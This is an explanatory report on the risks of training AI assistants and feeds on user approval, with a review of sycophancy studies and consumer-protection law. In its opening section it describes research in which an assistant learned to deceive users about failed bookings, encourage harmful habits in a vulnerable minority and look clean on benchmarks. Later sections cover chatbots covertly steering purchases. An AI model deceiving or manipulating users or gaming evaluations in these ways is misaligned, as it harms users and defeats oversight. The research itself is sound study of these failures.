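*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines the possibility that a model treats most people well but manipulates the few who reward it for manipulation. This is harder to notice than a model flattering everybody, which OpenAI noticed within days.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four settings and gave a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant to produce more of what had earned approval, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

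| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Travel booking | No mention of a booking error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

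The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

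The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to change the assistant's behaviour in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in the booking setting stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

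Williams and colleagues used simulated users and instructed them to reward harm, so their experiments can't show how often real feedback would produce a manipulative assistant. They do show that an assistant can learn to identify a vulnerable minority of users if one exists and the conversation contains clues to who belongs to it. Personalised advertising gives more ads to the most tolerant listeners for much the same reason. The average approval rating would rise whether the assistant was honest or manipulative, so a firm that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has to read a sample of the highly rated conversations, particularly those with users who seem dependent on the assistant.

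### What flattery does to judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how AI flattery affects people. They first measured how common it was in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Across several kinds of question, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did.

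One of the study's data sets contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the writer in every selected post, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A model answering at random would also have sided with about half the writers, so this result is only weak evidence that the models favour users. The comparison on general requests for advice is better evidence, because human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models did so far more often.

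Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict as the person Reddit users had blamed, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
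| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about their own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, participants who received approval from the chatbot rated its answers about 9% better, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again than those who received disapproval. A company that trained on those ratings would move its model towards the approving version, which made people less willing to apologise.

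Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much, so a disclosure label would be a weak safeguard. Participants also often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The study's design leaves some doubt about how much harm flattery does by itself. In the live chat, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some may have been right to feel vindicated. The study mainly measured intentions, but participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict.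 In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had received approval.

*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. People may still adopt poorly reasoned advice when it flatters them, because they have little cause to examine the reasons for a conclusion they already favour.

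### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, added the neutral chatbot that the earlier study lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

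| Measure, flattering against neutral chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |

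The harm is small. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it is less certain than the study's main outcomes. Mood didn't differ between the chatbots, which Ibrahim and colleagues note agrees with other trials of similar length. One of these, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users over 20 daily sessions.

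In an experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that party's view less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical chatbot. Blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise, so the finding doesn't overturn Cheng and colleagues' result.

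The preference for flattery held up better. Another 500 people talked briefly with unlabelled versions of all three chatbots and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI proposed letting users choose among several default personalities, and this experiment suggests that many would choose a flattering one.

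Withholding the flattering version can be criticised as paternalistic, just as ranking by survey answers can. That criticism is fair when people know they are choosing a sympathetic listener. It is harder to apply to people who described the flattering chatbot as objective, because they had asked for an outside opinion and thought they were getting one.

### Time with a chatbot and well-being

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, of how chatbot design affects loneliness and dependence. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

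Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. A firm that measured success by time spent would have counted this as a 42% improvement. The first version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment is questionable because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. In a later revision, the researchers report no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

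People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the trial than others who had started out equally lonely. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial can't show which, because nobody was randomly assigned to heavy use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether using ChatGPT at all leaves people better or worse off.

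Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, and analysed 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, while most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral ways or for practical tasks. If harm is similarly concentrated, a firm would learn more about it by following its heaviest users separately, as the researchers did for voice conversations, than by running a larger general survey.

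### Ratings given in hindsight

If immediate approval is the problem, a firm could ask users for the rating later, when they know how the advice turned out. That takes time, and many users would never answer. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using a language model to simulate what would happen after the user follows the advice, and collecting the rating after the simulation.

Suppose a shopper asks whether a $300 television has a certain feature, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The shopper is pleased and would give five stars. In the simulation, the television arrives without the feature, and the shopper lowers the rating to one star. Training on this later rating teaches the assistant to admit what it doesn't know.

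In the paper's tests, users were more satisfied at first with the model trained on immediate ratings. The model trained on hindsight feedback got better ratings later, its users' purchases met their needs better, and fewer of them regretted their decisions.

Simulated hindsight works best when the outcome is easy to predict, as it is for a missing feature. Nobody can reliably simulate how a marriage will go after an argument, and a model that tends to flatter may also predict flattering outcomes. A firm would need some real delayed ratings to check the simulation, just as a surrogate index needs a few long experiments. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* argues for collecting such judgements from users as their circumstances change.

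### Advertising and purchases

Revenue creates a further pressure, in addition to the pull towards flattery. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. But return visits don't show whether an assistant is useful or flattering, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to go back to the chatbot that took their side.

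In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Even if the company keeps these promises, advertising gives it a new reason to want more conversations. OpenAI also said it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily check this.

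Purchases create a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each sale. The company said product results were unsponsored and unaffected by the fee. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, one factor in ranking them was whether they offered Instant Checkout. Using that factor may be convenient for the buyer, but it also favours merchants who pay the fee.

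Experiments suggest users would be slow to notice if an assistant favoured paying sellers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot put personalised product advertisements in its answers. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones, so thumbs ratings would have rewarded hiding them.

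Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro measured how a chatbot's persuasion affects people's choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). About 2,000 people picked a book to keep, using either a conventional search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so without any influence about 20% of people would have picked one. When the search page displayed sponsored books prominently, 22% did. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% did, and most didn't realise it was steering them. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

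The experiment shows how much a seller could gain by paying for a recommendation, and so how much a company gives up if it keeps recommendations independent. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and the experiment doesn't show that people regretted their choice.

Ratings given in hindsight would reveal only some of this bias. A shopper whose assistant buys a $60 lamp may be happy with it a month later without ever learning that another shop sold the same lamp for $45. To detect this loss, a firm has to compare a sample of purchases with the offers its assistant passed over.

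## Why firms adopt or reject welfare terms, and what the law requires

A firm that cares only about profit will value its users' welfare only as far as that welfare raises revenue. It can do so because satisfied customers return, recommend the service or agree to pay more. Suppose a change would cost a shop $1 per customer and leave each customer $4 better off. The shop gains only if it recovers more than a quarter of that $4 as revenue. Otherwise it will reject the change, even though the benefit to customers is four times the cost.

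### When welfare pays for itself

The same reasoning applies to designs that harm users. The future profit that a firm risks on each customer is roughly

expected loss = N × B × L × V

where N is the chance that the customer notices the harm, B the chance that someone who notices blames the firm, L the chance that someone who blames the firm leaves, and V the profit it would have made from that person later. Suppose hiding a fee would earn each of two invented firms an extra $5 per customer this year.

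| | Weekly grocery delivery | Concert tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the fee (N) | 80% | 50% |
| Blames the firm (B) | 90% | 50% |
| Leaves (L) | 20% | 5% |
| Future profit at stake (V) | $300 | $30 |
| Expected loss | $43.20 | $0.38 |

Regardless of how honest their managers are, the grocery service would lose more than eight times what it gained, while the ticket site would keep nearly all of the $5.

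Frequent use raises V and gives people more chances to notice a fault. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week and could see the change. Easy switching raises L, which must have been low for Google search if the company could worsen its results without losing revenue, as its internal study found. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) similarly argues that ticketing platforms charge excessive service fees because buyers have few options. The $11 billion a year also includes resellers' mark-ups, so it doesn't measure the effect of weak competition alone.

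Some harms cost the firm almost no revenue. A person who sleeps badly after an evening of short videos may blame their own lack of willpower, which makes B small. A shopper whose assistant passed over a cheaper lamp never finds out, so N is zero. Longer tests won't give a profit-seeking firm a reason to prevent such harms, because there is almost no lost revenue to detect.

A firm's business model also affects its incentive to adopt welfare terms. A service that sells advertising earns from time people later regret as well as from time they value, and the experiments described earlier found that users tolerate a lot of advertising before they leave. A subscription service has more reason to care whether customers are glad they joined, because it loses their future payments when they cancel. But this holds only if cancelling is easy. If cancelling takes six screens, the firm also earns from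 people who no longer want the service.

### Pressures inside the firm

Firms also reject welfare terms that would pay for themselves. *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), blames this partly on companies rewarding product teams for short-term gains in usage, and on investors rewarding companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers.

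Management turnover shortens the horizon further. Suppose a change earns $1 million now and loses $2 million three years later. At a discount rate of 10%, the loss is worth $1.5 million today, so the firm should reject the change. But a manager with a 70% chance each year of staying in the post has only a 34% chance of being there when the loss arrives. If managers count only the results they will have to answer for, the loss shrinks to about $0.5 million and the change looks worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, a change that reduced lifetime value kept total earnings above the old version's until the seventh year, when few of the people who approved it would still be in the same job.

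Dividing work between teams has a similar effect. If different teams run checkout and retention, the checkout team gets credit for the sales that a hidden fee brings in, while the retention team has to explain why customers leave. A firm can reduce this problem by judging both teams on the same year-long holdback. Managers then have as much reason as the firm's owners to consider long-term results, but no more reason than the owners to put users' welfare ahead of profit.

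### The case that competition is enough

There is good evidence for the opposing view that competition and choice already protect users. YouTube and Facebook added quality terms to their rankings, and Google halved its mobile advertising, though no law required them to. People used platforms less when given chronological feeds. Goodman and colleagues estimate the net benefit from Facebook at about $3.40 a day, which suggests that users get a lot from the service as it is. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could.

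This evidence counts strongly against the idea that people would be better off without ranked feeds. It gives weaker support to what those feeds maximise. The survey question was about personalisation, and people who want a personalised feed can still prefer one trained on what they value to one trained on what they click. Few services offer that choice. People may also stay on social networks because everyone else does, like the students who wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid for the whole university to leave.

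Competition can even help hidden charges persist, as Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and half of all guests pay $30 for extras that cost the hotel nothing and that an informed guest could avoid. Competition pushes the room rate down to $85. A rival that charges $100 upfront and warns travellers about the extras wins no customers, because the warning teaches them to book the $85 room and skip the extras.

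Mandatory fees differ because a buyer who knows about them still has to pay, so an honest rival can win over anyone who believes its warning. But a shopper who compares only the first prices shown on two ticket sites will think the honest site is more expensive, and StubHub gave up showing full prices after two years. A law that makes every seller show full prices removes that disadvantage.

### What the law now requires

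A legal duty works like the floors described earlier. The firm still maximises profit, but only among the options the law allows. Some rules also raise the commercial return on welfare. Requiring firms to show full prices makes fees easier to notice, and requiring easy cancellation makes unhappy customers more likely to leave.

| Law | What it requires | What it governs | Status in December 2026 |
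|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on ticket and lodging fees | A total price that includes mandatory fees | Interface | Took effect in May 2025 |
| US settlement over Amazon Prime | A clear way to decline and an easy way to cancel | Interface | Agreed in September 2025, binds only Amazon |
| EU Digital Services Act | No manipulative design, an explanation of ranking, and extra duties for very large platforms | Both | In force |
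| EU Digital Fairness Act | No deceptive design by any trader, and an off switch for addictive features | Mostly interface | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Action against foreseeable serious harm, and a choice of default feed | Both | Passed on 25 November 2026, applies after a year |

None of these laws tells a firm to put a welfare term in its ranking formula.

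### Fees and subscriptions in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, including mandatory charges, more prominently than any other price. Sellers may leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras at first, but must disclose them before the customer agrees to pay. StubHub's 2015 design would break this rule.

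The FTC's rule on hidden fees covers only event tickets and short-term lodging, so in other trades the agency mostly relies on its general powers against deception, one case at a time. Money Talks News' *The FTC Just Went After 3 Companies for Hidden Fees* (2026) describes fees hidden in rent, a 99-cent charge on takeaway food and a charge behind a pop-up. The travel app Hopper agreed to pay $35 million to settle a complaint about its fees, according to Law360's *Travel App Hopper To Pay $35M To Settle FTC Fee Complaint*. A firm that lets a bandit algorithm move its fees around the page therefore takes a legal risk even if it doesn't sell tickets or rooms.

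In the Amazon case, the FTC alleged that the company enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and a simple way to cancel. For an automated system that chooses between page designs, such terms work like a ban on one design, because the software can't select a design that engineers have removed from its options, whatever the weights in its formula.

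### Europe's present and proposed rules

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids online platforms, including marketplaces, from deceiving or manipulating people through interface design. Platforms must also state the main criteria behind their recommendations and explain why some matter more than others. From this, a user might learn that the objective gives predicted comments more weight than likes, but not how often it serves them badly.

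Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. They must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling for every recommender system they run. Each year they must assess the risks from their services, including risks to physical and mental well-being, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The duty to assess and reduce risks comes closest to regulating the objective, since changing the ranking is one way to comply. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that a short-video platform's design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Because the finding is preliminary, it doesn't settle how much a platform must change.

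The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces covers only platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Its annex lists ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Free trials could no longer become paid plans unless the customer actively accepted, and customers could cancel online in a few clicks. Shop pages built by language models would often break these rules, judging by how many manipulative cancellation pages the models produced in researchers' tests.

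Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that under the proposal, continuing to use a service would also count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A design that manipulates people into scrolling for another hour could then be unlawful even if they bought nothing. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

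For adults, the main remedy is an off switch for features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. The Commission considered having firms switch these features off by default. It decided against this partly because of the disruption to business models, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to resent. Meta's experience with hidden like counts supports her concern about defaults, since far more users kept the setting when it was already on than turned it on themselves.

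The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal. Its rules would apply a year after it became law, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Fines of that size may not deter firms by themselves. If a manipulative design adds 1% to a firm's turnover, nearly all of it profit, the design is profitable unless the yearly chance of the maximum fine exceeds one in six. If the typical fine is a third of the maximum, the chance must exceed one in two. An order to remove the design, like the terms Amazon accepted, doesn't depend on whether the expected fine exceeds the profit.

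### Australia's choice of feed

Under the Australian law, social media platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), which describes the September draft, gives the options as personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice must last, and GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) contrasts this with an app that has a "Following" tab but returns to recommendations at every visit.

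The government called the scheme a "neutral choice" rather than opt-in or opt-out, according to Secomb in *Anika Wells' social media algorithm laws questioned*. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred feeds without recommendations as the default. Much of the scheme's effect will depend on which feed people get if they dismiss the notification. The vote gave the communications minister power to make the detailed rules, and the government has been consulting on them.

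The second option lets people choose whose posts appear but, as GeekRadar points out, leaves open how the service orders them. Unless the rules forbid it, a platform could still rank posts from a person's friends by predicted engagement. Moehring and colleagues object more generally that the choice between today's feeds and unpersonalised ones is a false one, because better-designed recommendations are also possible. The chronological feeds tested in 2020 support that objection because they showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

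The law also requires platforms to assess the risks of addictive design, such as endless scrolling and popularity counts, and lets people sue a platform that breaches its duty (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. However, the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election (ABC News, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*).

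### Judging platforms by long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends judging platforms by long-term user value, which it defines in terms of people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Each platform could choose how to pursue this. When users don't adjust the controls, a platform may be able to infer what they want from the accounts they follow. It could also ask a small group of users to work out in detail what it should aim for in its recommendations, then apply their conclusions to everyone.

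The institute also proposes that platforms run long holdbacks and publish the results. For example, a platform could keep 1% of its users on the January version for a year, give everyone else each new launch, and then ask both groups whether they regret the time they spent. If 30% normally regret it, detecting a rise to 31% takes about 34,000 answers per group. If 2% of people respond, the platform would have to ask 1.7 million people in each group, so a 1% holdback would be large enough only at a service with at least about 170 million users. A smaller shop could publish returns, refunds and complaints, which it records for every customer.

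A holdback measures changes in welfare rather than its level, so a platform that was already bad in January and stayed the same would report no harm. The outside surveys of regret that the institute suggests would help, because they show how many people wish they had used a service less, and the firm doesn't choose the wording. Comparing platforms by these surveys still requires care, since people who use a dating app may differ from those who use a video service. Neither method would detect harm to people who don't use the service.

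### Could an outsider check the formula?

An auditor who reads the ranking code can confirm that it contains a welfare term, but not that the term affects the rankings. A large weight has little effect if the predicted signal barely varies, and a term that duplicates the purchase prediction may just raise the weight on sales. To measure the term's effect, the auditor would have to get the model's predictions for a sample of real requests and rank the results with and without the term. The check would also go out of date quickly. X changed its published weights within months, and routine retraining can shift a term's influence even if the formula stays the same.

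Checking results avoids much of this work. Volunteers with browser extensions have shown that outsiders can compare a platform's ranking with alternatives, though mostly on desktop computers. To study phone use or long-run effects, outsiders need the firm's cooperation or a legal right to its data. They would also need the list of outcomes before the experiment began, because a firm that measured forty outcomes could otherwise publish only the five that improved.

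### Objections to regulation

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. The Commission estimates that its proposal would bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year and, as 张 reports, cost firms €678 million a year. This ratio of about twenty to one is uncertain, partly because the benefits include a value for lost time, which depends on a judgment about which hours people would rather have back. The cost figure also apparently covers only spending on compliance, and not the sales that firms lose when they stop using designs that increase conversion.

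Firms can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose, for instance by making the off switch hard to find. The Digital Fairness Act would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its new rules. Gaming a measured outcome is harder to forbid. If regulators judged platforms by users' regret, a platform could reduce reported regret by showing people photos of their friends just before the survey. An independent survey at a random time would prevent that trick, but not every other way of gaming the measure.

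The deepest disagreement is over who decides what is good for people. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. ITIF is right that authorities would have to judge how much use is too much, but there can be evidence of a problem without a diagnosis. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people who could set limits on their own phones did so and used them less. In Australia, Taylor called the duty of care "a blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

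These criticisms are stronger against some rules than others. A duty to reduce harmful content requires somebody to decide what is harmful, and large fines give platforms a reason to remove too much. Requiring sellers to display the full price of a ticket does not depend on a view about how people should live. An off switch leaves the decision to each user, although the evidence on defaults suggests few people will use it unless the service asks them to choose.
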